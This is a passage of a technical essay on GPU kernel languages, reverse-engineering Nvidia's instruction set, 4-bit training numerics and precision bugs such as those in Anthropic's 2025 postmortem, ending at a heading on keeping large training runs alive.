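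The first figure comes from a programmer's worklog, *How to Optimize a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance*, and applies "on a good day". The Triton tutorial calls its kernel on par with cuBLAS, but Triton was slower at 26 of 31 matrix sizes in the tutorial's own benchmark. The cuTile figure is weaker evidence because it comes from Morano (2026), *NVIDIA cuTile Python Guide Shows 90% cuBLAS Performance for Matrix Ops*, a news summary of Nvidia's guide.

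HipKittens is ThunderKittens' successor for AMD chips. According to *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025), a handful of experts had written the fastest AMD kernels in assembly, which left many operations without a fast version. AMD's own kernel for one kind of attention backward pass ran at 30% of the best speed Hu and colleagues achieved. Their matrix multiplications were 1.3 to 3 times as fast as Triton's on AMD chips.

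In their MLSys 2026 slides, Hu and colleagues compare the speed of 16-bit matrix multiplication in their library, HipKittens, with Nvidia's CUTLASS. HipKittens reached 1,605 trillion operations a second on an AMD MI355X, while CUTLASS reached 1,570 trillion on an Nvidia B200 and ThunderKittens 1,538 trillion. A small library can therefore make an AMD GPU about as fast as Nvidia's at this task. However, HipKittens reached only 64% of the MI355X's rated peak of 2,500 trillion, while CUTLASS reached 71% of the B200's 2,200 trillion.

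The tile operations carried over from Nvidia's chips, but AMD's chips needed a different schedule. Fast kernels on Nvidia GPUs assign some warps to loading and others to computing. The AMD kernel reached only 1,278 trillion operations a second with that arrangement, because AMD's hardware divides registers equally among all the warps, and the loading warps took up registers that the computing warps needed for a larger tile. Hu and colleagues instead had each warp alternate between loading and computing. AMD's compiler also did not let the matrix instructions read from certain registers, although the hardware allows it. When the team bypassed the compiler and assigned registers by hand, their attention backward pass sped up from 855 to 1,024 trillion operations a second at 4,096 tokens, slightly faster than AMD's assembly.

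They also measured how much more code it takes to get the last part of the performance. For 8-bit matrix multiplication, a finer schedule took 183 lines instead of the simple schedule's 48 and gained 3%. For the attention backward pass, it took 989 lines instead of 331 and gained 22%.

### Designing the compiler and the agent together

CAKE, from Nvidia and Carnegie Mellon University, is a language designed for AI agents to write. The agent specifies the groups of warps, the buffers and every wait between groups, and the compiler derives the addresses and other bookkeeping. Before any code runs on a GPU, the compiler checks the program for synchronization and memory errors and points to the part that caused them, whereas in CUDA the only sign of the same bug might be a kernel that hangs.

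Ye and colleagues tested whether this helps by having the same agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, write a kernel either in CAKE or directly in CUDA and PTX. The kernel performed a step in k-means clustering, finding the nearest of 1,024 cluster centers for each of 65,536 points. The agent had a budget of 80 million tokens per run and could not see any existing low-level version. On a B200, the median run with CAKE produced a kernel 1.144 times as fast as a tuned Triton kernel, compared with 0.928 times as fast with CUDA. The median working time was 1.9 hours with CAKE and 3.7 hours with CUDA.

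The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only three runs each in CAKE and CUDA. The best CUDA run reached 1.151, above the CAKE median. None of the CUDA runs had leveled off when the budget ended, so more tokens might have narrowed the gap. The agents also rewrote 11 existing expert kernels, sometimes looking at the originals, and ten of the rewrites matched or beat the reference. The CAKE version of FlashAttention-4's forward pass took 430 lines, compared with 2,369 in the original's device code, and ran at practically the same speed.

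The agents also work on the compiler. When a kind of bug recurs, they add an automatic check for it, and when a kernel needs something the language can't express, they propose an extension. They test each change on more than 400 cases, and people decide which changes to merge. People also steered the original design towards the way Blackwell GPUs work. The checks can miss errors and reject valid programs, so kernels still have to pass numerical tests on a real GPU.

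### Whether these languages widen or thin the pool of experts

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's technology chief, told AI Business in 2021 that Triton let researchers with "no GPU experience" write very fast GPU code. Some of the ThunderKittens kernel writers were undergraduates who had never used CUDA. These cases suggest that tile languages let more people write a usable kernel. The HipKittens kernels are not only usable but compete with AMD's assembly, and three people did most of their design and implementation. The project's slides list two of AMD's own libraries under community adoption.

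The opposite case is that Triton programmers never have to place a wait or arrange data for a tensor core, so they may not recognize the problem when the compiler gets it wrong. Hu and colleagues argue in their slides that compilers hinder understanding as well as block access to the hardware. In their own work, for example, they had to write a program to find out which threads in a warp access shared memory together, because AMD's instruction manual leaves this out. A programmer who knew only Triton would have had little reason to investigate this.

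The compilers also concentrate responsibility in their developers, because kernels in Triton or cuTile can use a new chip's new instructions only after those developers add support. CUDA Tile's compiler developers work for the company that makes the chip. CAKE could reduce the work of maintaining a compiler, but it still needs people who can judge whether a new rule is correct before it is merged.

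The two arguments are compatible, because the number of people writing kernels can grow while the number who understand the machine code shrinks. The evidence for the growth is anecdotal but direct. The decline is a plausible prediction about incentives, and none of this work shows that it has happened. The prediction is more convincing for Triton and cuTile than for ThunderKittens, CuTe DSL and FlyDSL, whose users still have to think about registers, memory and timing.

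Contribution records could settle much of this. For public kernel libraries, researchers could count the people each year whose accepted code uses tile languages, and those whose code uses CUTLASS, PTX or assembly. If the second count fell while the first rose, that would support the thinning argument, provided the work had not moved into companies' private code. Tracking individual contributors would show whether people who start in Triton later move down to Gluon or to the compiler itself. Researchers could measure the new dependence by each compiler's truck factor, the smallest number of departures that would leave most of its code without anyone who knows it.

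A controlled test would get closer to the safety question. Researchers could give programmers trained in different languages a kernel that a compiler had translated wrongly or made needlessly slow, and record who finds the cause without help from AI. Another measure is how long it takes for fast kernels to appear after each new GPU generation is released. Spector and colleagues put the wait between the H100 and FlashAttention-3 at more than two years. If the wait gets shorter and more teams produce the first fast kernels, the pool is probably widening at the level that matters most. The count would have to separate kernels written by people from those written by agents.

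## Closed libraries and undocumented instruction sets

A programmer who suspects that a compiler has mistranslated a kernel has to compare the source code with the machine code, and sometimes examine the driver and the chip too. Nvidia publishes the source code of some of these layers and ships the others only in compiled form.

### What Nvidia publishes and what it keeps

Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, a reference page for developers of open graphics drivers, lists much of what Nvidia has released. Stapleton (2026), in *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack*, describes what remains closed. In late 2026 the division was as follows:

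| Part | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| CUTLASS kernel library | Source code |
| NCCL communication library | Source code |
| PTX | Full manual |
| Linux driver module, the part of the driver inside the operating system | Source code, for GPUs since the Turing generation |
| `ptxas`, the PTX-to-SASS translator | Compiled program |
| SASS | Disassembler and a list of instructions |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Compiled libraries |
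| `libcuda`, the driver library that CUDA programs call | Compiled library |
| GSP firmware, which runs on a control processor inside the GPU | Compiled code with Nvidia's signature |

Nvidia has been opening parts of its closed software one at a time. In August 2026 it open-sourced cuFile, its interface for fast transfers between storage and GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open sources cuFile API, accelerating GPU read/write capability for high-speed storage* (2026).

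Readable code can still be hard to use. A programmer who blogs as salykova found little introductory material on how CUTLASS works inside. Publishing code also doesn't oblige Nvidia to help people adapt it. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Nvidia declined in 2025 to help AMD adapt its own version of the communication library to a coming rewrite. But in June 2026 Nvidia accepted AMD's code into NIXL, another of Nvidia's data-transfer libraries.

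Nvidia's manual describes each SASS instruction in a few words. Four of Blackwell's tensor-core instructions share one description, "Uniform Matrix Multiply and Accumulate". Red Hat, the Linux company, has Nvidia documents on instruction timings, but under a non-disclosure agreement. Mesa's page lists two people developers can ask by chat for a missing timing.

### Recovering the instruction set

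Nvidia's disassembler prints a kernel's SASS, but the company offers no assembler to turn SASS back into machine code. Outsiders have built their own by compiling known programs and comparing the text with the bits. The sample kernel in Nvidia's manual, which adds two lists of numbers, shows how this works. It loads one number from each list:

```
LDG.E R2, desc[UR4][R2.64]     0x0000000402027981
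LDG.E R5, desc[UR4][R4.64]     0x0000000404057981
```

The numbers on the right are the first 64 of each instruction's 128 bits, in hexadecimal, where two digits stand for eight bits. Both end in `7981`, where `981` identifies the operation and `7` is a condition that is always true. The first load uses register 2 for both its address and its result, so it doesn't show which `02` is which. The second takes its address from register 4 and puts its result in register 5. Reading from the right, the result register therefore comes straight after `7981`, then the address register.

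Hayes, Hua and colleagues (2019) automated this comparison in *Decoding CUDA Binary*. For each new instruction, their program first treated every bit as possibly significant and recorded each place where an operand's value might be. In one of their examples, the pattern for register 9 appeared in three places. The program ruled out some candidates with each further example of the instruction.

To get more examples, they took a known instruction, flipped a single bit, put the result back into a program and disassembled it. If the text changed from `R2` to `R3`, the bit was part of the register number. The disassembler could crash on invalid bit patterns, so they mostly avoided flipping the bits that identify the operation. Their software then generated an assembler, and it worked for four consecutive GPU generations, from Fermi to Pascal.

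An assembler must also encode instruction timing. Since the Kepler generation, Nvidia's compiler has decided how long each instruction must wait for earlier ones and written this into the machine code. Kepler programs have a set of these scheduling codes in every eighth slot, Maxwell and Pascal programs have one in every fourth, and since Volta each instruction has contained its own. If a code is wrong, an instruction can read a register before the new value arrives, and the kernel can return a wrong number without an error message.

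### From maxas to Rubin

Programmers had already built assemblers for Nvidia's Fermi and Kepler GPUs when Scott Gray wrote maxas for the Maxwell generation. Gray had studied Nvidia's matrix kernels and concluded that the company wrote them in an assembler it did not distribute. Maxas let programmers choose registers and instruction timing themselves. *maxDNN* (2015) applied ideas from Gray's matrix kernel to a kernel for image-recognition networks and reached 96.3% computational efficiency on typical networks.

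Most generations brought a new instruction set, so the work had to start again. Intel ended up with maxas and has stopped maintaining it. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) measures Hopper's caches. This required exact control of the chip's instructions, which neither CUDA nor PTX allows, so the researchers first had to extend CuAssembler, an open assembler, to support Hopper.

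Other people have recovered the instruction set more directly. Nvidia's disassembler unpacks an internal description of it while running, and a public project called DocumentSASS captures that text. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) describes a toolchain that turns the text into a machine-readable specification. *Introducing SASSquatch*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports a test on a real GPU of all 4,096 values of the 12 bits that identify an operation. The chip accepted 141 values and rejected 3,940 as illegal, while 14 timed out and one gave a wrong output.

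*Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F₂ Linear Algebra* (Gai, 2026) has the widest coverage of recent data-center chips. Its assembler, F2Asm, treats each bit of machine code as the XOR of certain bits in the instruction's registers and other values, so it can combine known encodings to derive new ones. (XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.) In a small worked example, the input 1100 encodes as 10011111, and 1000 encodes as 10100101. XORing the two inputs gives 0100 and XORing the two outputs gives 00111010, so 0100 encodes as 00111010, although it was not among the examples. If no combination of known examples produces an input, F2Asm reports it as unsupported and outputs nothing.

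Gai trained F2Asm on 213 million instructions from 3,225 compiled files for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. F2Asm then disassembled and reassembled every file, reproducing all 3.4 billion bytes of machine code. Coverage was lower on new programs. Before Gai added examples from them, a Rubin version supported 81.5% of the instructions in files from Nvidia's cuTile and 85.4% of those from a molecular-simulation package. F2Asm does not choose scheduling codes, so the user must supply them.

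Gai also found that Nvidia's disassembler sometimes prints the same text for different machine instructions. For Rubin, it omitted a modifier from a synchronization instruction, although one bit of the machine code encoded that modifier. An expert who reads only the disassembler's output can therefore miss the difference.

### The clean-room toolchain for the GB10

F2Asm does not yet cover the GB10, the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's DGX Spark computer. On 22 October 2026 Stapleton published CUDA++, a replacement for most of that machine's CUDA software. Stapleton built it alone by directing AI coding agents. It runs kernels without any Nvidia compiler, PTX, `libcuda` or cuBLAS.

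The agents' work had three parts. The first was a program of about 900 lines that sends the driver module the requests `libcuda` would normally send. Nvidia's public header files gave enough information to write it, and *LibreCUDA*, another open project, launches compiled CUDA programs in a similar way. The second was recovering the instruction encoding. Stapleton used Nvidia's compiler on small test kernels, Mesa's open compiler, and the chip itself, trying models of the arithmetic until one matched every output bit for bit. The third was launching kernels, which CUDA++ does by building lists of commands in the order that Mesa's open driver uses.

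Stapleton checked each stage on the hardware. The tests included mutation tests, which break the code on purpose to see whether the tests fail. For nine functions of a single number, such as exponentials, the toolchain ran all 2^32 possible 32-bit inputs. The first kernel ran on 26 September. On 21 October the toolchain served a 35-billion-parameter language model, and its output was identical to an exact reference calculated on the CPU. The toolchain's own probes measured 115 trillion operations a second on the tensor cores, which is a ceiling for this chip, not a comparison with cuBLAS. The code and test records are public, so anyone with the machine can rerun the checks.

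The toolchain still runs on Nvidia's open driver module, and the firmware has to be Nvidia's because the chip verifies its signature. Stapleton publishes a list of features that nobody has yet proved to work. The method depends on Nvidia's compiler as a reference, so nobody could repeat the work for a new GPU generation until that compiler supported it. The work also relied on Mesa's compiler and driver, which are built on years of reverse engineering by other people.

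Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, an open substitute for Nvidia's driver module, which Stapleton kept. Its developers also used AI to reverse-engineer the module. nvdriver still needs Nvidia's closed `libcuda` and math libraries. The developers target nine GPU generations but have tested mainly on the Tesla V100, a Volta chip. The project's creator is looking for co-maintainers.

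AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to reverse engineer undocumented GPU hardware. Chen and Patel, for instance, had Anthropic's Claude write a tool to map Blackwell's unequal groups of SMs, which Nvidia barely documents. This does not necessarily mean that more people understand the stack, because an engineer can confirm that an instruction encoding is right by testing it on the chip, without being able to write the assembler.

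### AMD's open compiler

AMD publishes manuals for its GPUs' instruction sets, although the HipKittens team found a gap in them. AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source. Shan and colleagues argued in July 2026 that this openness leaves AMD better placed than Nvidia when agents write much of the software. An agent, like a person, can trace a fault through code it can read, change the code and rebuild it. With a closed library, it has to infer the cause from outputs and disassembled machine code.

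They read AMD's public compiler and kernel libraries and found that its next chip, the MI455X, directly supports the 4-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell. The matrix hardware on AMD's previous chip supports only a different 4-bit format.

A DeepSeek model on AMD chips produced fluent but wrong text at some batch sizes and scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Open source code helped engineers trace the fault to a buffer that an AMD kernel did not set to zero before use, and they patched it in June 2026. A smaller fault still lowers the score to about 80% when the server handles 64 requests at once, against 94% at other settings. AMD attributes this to rare rounding cases in its low-precision kernels and has declined to make it a priority.

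The evidence that openness gives AMD an advantage is weaker. Shan and colleagues also report that their own agents fixed bugs in open serving systems, including Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, so openness helped there as well. Agents can also write fast kernels for Nvidia chips without the source of cuBLAS or `ptxas`, as Ye and colleagues showed with CAKE. Agents need GPUs to test their code on, and Shan and colleagues name AMD's shortage of these as a major risk. Openness probably matters more for finding faults in existing code than for writing new kernels.

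### How far down an outsider can follow a bug

Suppose a model returns wrong answers on an Nvidia GPU. If the kernel comes from CUTLASS or FlashAttention, an expert outside the company can read its source, extract the PTX from the compiled program and check each instruction against the manual. The expert can then use the disassembler to get the SASS. If the PTX is right and the SASS is wrong, the fault is in `ptxas`. On Hopper, Blackwell or Rubin, the expert can use F2Asm to alter the suspect instruction, then rebuild the program to see whether the answer changes. Only Nvidia can repair `ptxas`, so everyone else has to rewrite the kernel to avoid the fault.

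The search is slower inside cuBLAS or cuDNN, where the expert has the machine code but not the source code. *CuLifter* (2026) can translate SASS into LLVM IR, which ordinary compiler tools can analyse, but it does not restore the names and comments from the source code.

The driver is partly visible. Finn (2026), in *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, followed one small kernel from the compiler to the chip and found that running it took about 900 requests to the driver. Finn credited the work to curiosity and "(machine-enhanced) persistence". An outsider can log such requests and read the driver module that receives them. With firmware and circuits, an expert can show that the same instructions give different results on different chips or firmware versions, but usually cannot say why.

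Nvidia's own staff can read every layer and have the source code, timings and chip designs, so for most bugs a report to Nvidia is quicker than reverse engineering. But this leaves one company's employees to find and repair faults in the closed layers, and they choose which reports to work on. AMD made such a choice when it left the rounding fault unfixed, but other people can at least read that kernel and write a fix.

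Another reply is that testing does not require source code. *SFU-Sim* (2026) supports this by modeling Nvidia's instruction for functions such as exponentials in software and comparing the model bit for bit with the GPU's output, without Nvidia's source. But exhaustive tests are practical only for small operations. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a GPU can test in seconds. Adding two such numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and checking a trillion of them a second would take about seven months. Nobody can test a matrix multiplication this way, so testers have to sample, and a sample can miss faults like the AMD one, which appeared only at particular batch sizes.

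Testing is also more useful for locating faults than for explaining them. An outsider can run an open kernel and a closed one on the same inputs, show that the closed one is wrong, and use the open one instead. That can be enough to keep a model running, even if only Nvidia can find the cause of the fault.

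## Training with very low-precision numbers

A model can also go wrong when its kernels and compiler are correct, because every calculation rounds its result and the errors add up. Much of numerics specialists' recent work is on 4-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones.

### How chips store and add numbers

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its power of two, and a mantissa that holds its digits:

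value = ± (1 + mantissa fraction) × 2^exponent

Extra exponent bits widen the range between the smallest and largest numbers a format can represent, and extra mantissa bits put more numbers inside that range. Engineers name small formats by these two counts, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
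|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

When a result falls between two numbers that a format can represent, the chip normally rounds it to the nearer one. A result above the format's largest value overflows, and the chip either clips it or records infinity. A result too close to zero underflows and becomes zero.

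Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. A kernel that adds two 1s to 256 separately gets 256, because the chip rounds each result back down, but a kernel that adds the 1s together first gets 258. A kernel that added up a million 1s in BF16, one at a time, would get 256, which is why kernels usually keep running totals in 32 bits. The order of additions can change with the number of requests a server handles together, which helps explain why chatbots can answer the same question differently even with random sampling turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines this problem.

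### From 16 bits to 8

The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 0.00000006. Many gradients are smaller, so they underflow to zero and the weights stop learning. The standard remedy is loss scaling, in which the training code multiplies the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, by a large factor such as 1,024. This makes every gradient larger by the same factor, and the code divides the gradients by that factor in 32 bits before updating the weights. If something overflows, the code skips that update and lowers the factor. BF16 mostly removes the problem because it has the same exponent range as FP32 and gives up mantissa bits instead.

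Training at 8 bits needs more than one scaling factor for the whole model, because E4M3 stops at 448 and the values in different matrices can differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Engineers give each matrix, or each tile of a matrix, its own factor. Nvidia's 8-bit baseline, which follows DeepSeek's method, has one factor for every 128 × 128 tile of weights. Setting the factor from a matrix's current largest value takes an extra pass through memory, so Nvidia's Transformer Engine library can instead use the largest values from recent steps.

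### Two 4-bit formats

A 4-bit number in the E2M1 format can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Each small block of numbers therefore needs its own scale. The kernel divides the block by the scale before rounding, and the chip multiplies the scale back in after the matrix multiplication.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two 4-bit formats supported by Blackwell in which blocks of numbers share a scale. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, 16 numbers share a scale in E4M3, which allows eight steps between one power of two and the next. E4M3 covers a much smaller range than MXFP4's scale, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. Including the shared scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

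Suppose the largest number in a block is 5.1. The ideal scale would turn it into 6, the largest 4-bit value, so it would be 5.1 / 6 = 0.85. Leaving aside the whole-matrix scale, the two formats give:

- MXFP4: the nearest power of two is 1. 5.1 / 1 = 5.1, which rounds to 6. The stored value is 6 × 1 = 6, an error of 0.9.
- NVFP4: the nearest E4M3 number is 0.875. 5.1 / 0.875 = 5.83, which rounds to 6. The stored value is 6 × 0.875 = 5.25, an error of 0.15.

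A power-of-two scale can also leave some of the few available values unused. If the largest number in a block is 3.1, the ideal scale is just over 0.5. MXFP4 software usually rounds scales up to avoid clipping, so the scale becomes 1 and no number in the block uses the values 4 or 6.

Neither format handles outliers well. If one number in an NVFP4 block is 100, the scale becomes 16, and every number in the block with magnitude below 4 rounds to zero.

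### Keeping 4-bit training stable

Training does three matrix multiplications for each layer, which compute the layer's output, the gradients passed back to the previous layer, and the gradients of the layer's own weights. Nvidia's 2025 recipe does most of these multiplications in NVFP4 and adds four safeguards.

The recipe spreads each outlier across a group of 16 numbers with a random Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers by adding and subtracting them. A four-number version turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The kernel transforms both inputs of the weight-gradient multiplication, and the two transforms cancel in the product.

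Gradients get stochastic rounding. Rounding to the nearest value would always turn a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0, and the model would never learn from it. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1.

The weights in each 16 × 16 tile share one scale because the forward pass reads blocks along the rows of the weight matrix and the backward pass reads them along the columns. If row and column blocks had separate scales, the same weight could round to two different values, and the backward pass would compute gradients for a slightly different model.

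The last safeguard is to leave about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in BF16. When Nvidia's engineers put every such layer in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning the loss shot up instead of falling.

### How close 4-bit training comes

Nvidia used this recipe to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss on held-out text stayed within 1% of that of an 8-bit run for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Most benchmark scores were similar, but coding scores were about three points lower.

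On an 8-billion-parameter model, NVFP4 finished about 1.5% behind BF16 and MXFP4 about 2.5% behind. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to close the roughly 1% gap with NVFP4.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined Nvidia's recipe with newer techniques, including a way to round gradients that is as unbiased as stochastic rounding but adds less error. They narrowed the gap with BF16 by 0.24 percentage points on a dense model and by 0.36 on a mixture-of-experts model. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Stack FP4*, extended 4-bit arithmetic to attention and the optimizer, the code that updates the weights. Nvidia's largest published run trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which has 550 billion parameters, up to 55 billion of them active for each token.

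| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Just over 1.5%, against 8-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2%, against BF16 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | Under 0.81%, against BF16 |
| Ding and colleagues | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84%, against BF16 |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | Under 0.4%, against short BF16 branches |

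The last figure measures something narrower than the others, although it looks best. Nvidia took checkpoints at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued each in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, rather than training the whole model again in BF16. It then compared the losses. Each checkpoint already came from 4-bit training, so the comparison does not capture any damage from earlier in the run. It does show that training at this scale stayed stable.

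### A scale format with more range

A block scale is never negative, so NVFP4's E4M3 scales don't use their sign bit. UE5M3 uses that bit as a fifth exponent bit. The spacing between neighboring scales stays the same, but the largest scale rises from 448 to 61,440 and the smallest is 256 times smaller. In *Is Finer Better?* (2026), Fasoli, Kar and colleagues found that the extra range made the whole-matrix scale unnecessary in their tests on existing models. They judged that chips would need only small changes to support UE5M3.

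Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, used UE5M3's range to simplify training. Their recipe measures each matrix's largest value only once every 50 steps, since the values can grow about 137-fold before a scale overflows. It also drops the Hadamard transform and puts all 112 eligible layers in 4 bits. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was 1.9% higher than with BF16, compared with 2.1% higher for Nvidia's recipe. When they kept Nvidia's safeguards and changed only the scale format, the gap was 1.1%. Each figure comes from a single run.

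They also measured how much the safeguards slow training. With ordinary NVFP4 on a Blackwell chip, removing the Hadamard transform and the BF16 layers raised throughput by 21%. But a model they trained that way had repeated spikes in its loss and ended almost 8% behind BF16. No Blackwell chip supports UE5M3 scales, so they emulated the format in software, and the speedup from it is still a forecast for future hardware.

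The UE5M3 run was also too short to show that the format makes the BF16 layers unnecessary. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of a similar 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, it trained normally at first and diverged only after 300 billion tokens, well past the point where the UE5M3 run stopped.

### Why the skill is hard to write down

Late failures of this kind make short or small experiments misleading. In Agrusa and colleagues' comparison, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. The researchers concluded that short tests can reveal a catastrophic failure but not whether a recipe preserves accuracy. Nvidia's engineers also found that random sign flips in the Hadamard transform made no difference on small models but helped large ones over long runs.

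The symptoms also have other possible causes. The loss changes when the training data changes, the learning rate falls or the random seed differs. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, it jumped at 9 trillion tokens because the engineers had switched to a new blend of data. An engineer who sees a similar jump has to work out whether the data, the rounding or a faulty chip caused it. Benchmarks often cannot settle the question. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Agrusa and colleagues' recipe had a lower loss than Nvidia's but scored 7% worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Three runs of the same recipe had differed by almost 10% on that test.

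In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) tested new reinforcement-learning code by rewarding a small model for short answers. The model should have learned this in a few steps, but it did not learn. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them used different precisions, so they calculated different probabilities for the same text. The training algorithm limits how far those probabilities may move in one update, and the rounding differences alone triggered the limit. A poor learning rate could have produced the same failure.

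Some of the knowledge applies to only one chip. Hu, Luschi and Balanca ran the same 4-bit inputs through a Blackwell chip and an ordinary matrix multiplication. In one case the chip returned 0.1630859375 and the ordinary multiplication returned 0.162109375, the next BF16 number down. By reordering the inputs, they worked out that the chip appears to add products in groups of 64, round each group's total to the nearest FP32 number, and then add the groups in order, rounding towards zero. Training with an emulator that followed these rules gave a final loss 0.3% lower than training with ordinary multiplication, again with one run each. On AMD hardware, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) traced much of the instability to the weight-gradient multiplication in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*.

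### Anthropic's missing token

Rounding also affects models after training. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a precision problem that reached users of its Claude models, which run on Google, Nvidia and Amazon chips. In early August 2025 some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's engineers could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation. By late August the complaints were so frequent that the company opened an investigation, which found three overlapping bugs.

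From 5 August, one bug, unrelated to arithmetic, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers. Another bug was a wrong setting on TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the setting on 2 September, eight days after introducing it.

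The remaining bug took the longest to understand. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random from the most likely ones, usually enough of them to cover 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. In December 2024, engineers noticed that on TPUs the most likely token was sometimes missing from this group, and they added a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32. Google's XLA compiler therefore moved some steps to FP32 to save time, which its default settings allow. As a result, steps that should have used the same value for the highest probability used different ones. In a simplified example, the likeliest token has a probability of 0.4012, which BF16 stores as 0.4004. If one step sets the cutoff at 0.4012 in FP32 and another compares the BF16 copy with it,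 the likeliest token falls below the cutoff.

In August 2025, about eight months after adding the workaround, Anthropic merged a small test program that reproduced the mismatch. Its engineers then rewrote the token-selection code and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in XLA. The code used a fast, approximate operation to find the most likely tokens. This operation was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

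The fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on which operations ran before and after and whether debugging tools were on. The test program that Anthropic sent to Google's XLA engineers gave correct answers on a CPU.

Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the bug there. The engineers then switched to an exact operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved more of the calculation to FP32.

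Anthropic's tests had missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, pointing out that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results and doesn't check them. Theorem Labs, which develops software-testing methods, later showed that tests generated from a description of what the operation should do would have caught the fault, though Theorem Labs knew by then which operation to test.

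### How much is in papers and code

Much of this knowledge is now public. Nvidia has published its recipe, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* used open-source NVFP4 kernels from Transformer Engine. This allowed Hu, Luschi and Balanca, who used OpenAI's Codex extensively, to build and test a rival recipe. They checked their emulator by running one training step of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on both the emulator and the chip's own 4-bit path, and all 1.29 billion gradients matched exactly.

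However, they could not repeat Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter run exactly, because the company had not released its data mixture, random seed or limits on gradient size. The published reasons for each step are also less certain than the steps themselves. Nvidia's engineers presented their explanation for sharing scales across weight tiles as a hypothesis, and Agrusa and colleagues could only suggest why the last layers fail in 4 bits.

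Expertise also remains concentrated. Nvidia's 2025 paper credits 38 people with work on numerics and evaluations. At least four of its contributors, including Agrusa, also worked on the 2026 comparison, so some of the people who designed the best-known recipe also helped to judge it. Few other groups can afford trillion-token runs, and many of these failures appear only in runs of that size.

Anthropic's case shows that published knowledge can be insufficient. The compiler setting behind the precision mismatch was public and worked as intended, but the engineers still had to connect it with a token that occasionally went missing.

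## Keeping large training runs alive

One dead chip can stop a training run at once. Most large runs are synchronous, so every chip has to finish its share of a step and exchange gradients with the others before any of them starts the next. If a chip drops out, the exchange cannot finish. The operators then have to find and replace the faulty machine, restart the software on all the others and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state. The cluster has to repeat any work it did after that checkpoint.

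### How often large runs stop

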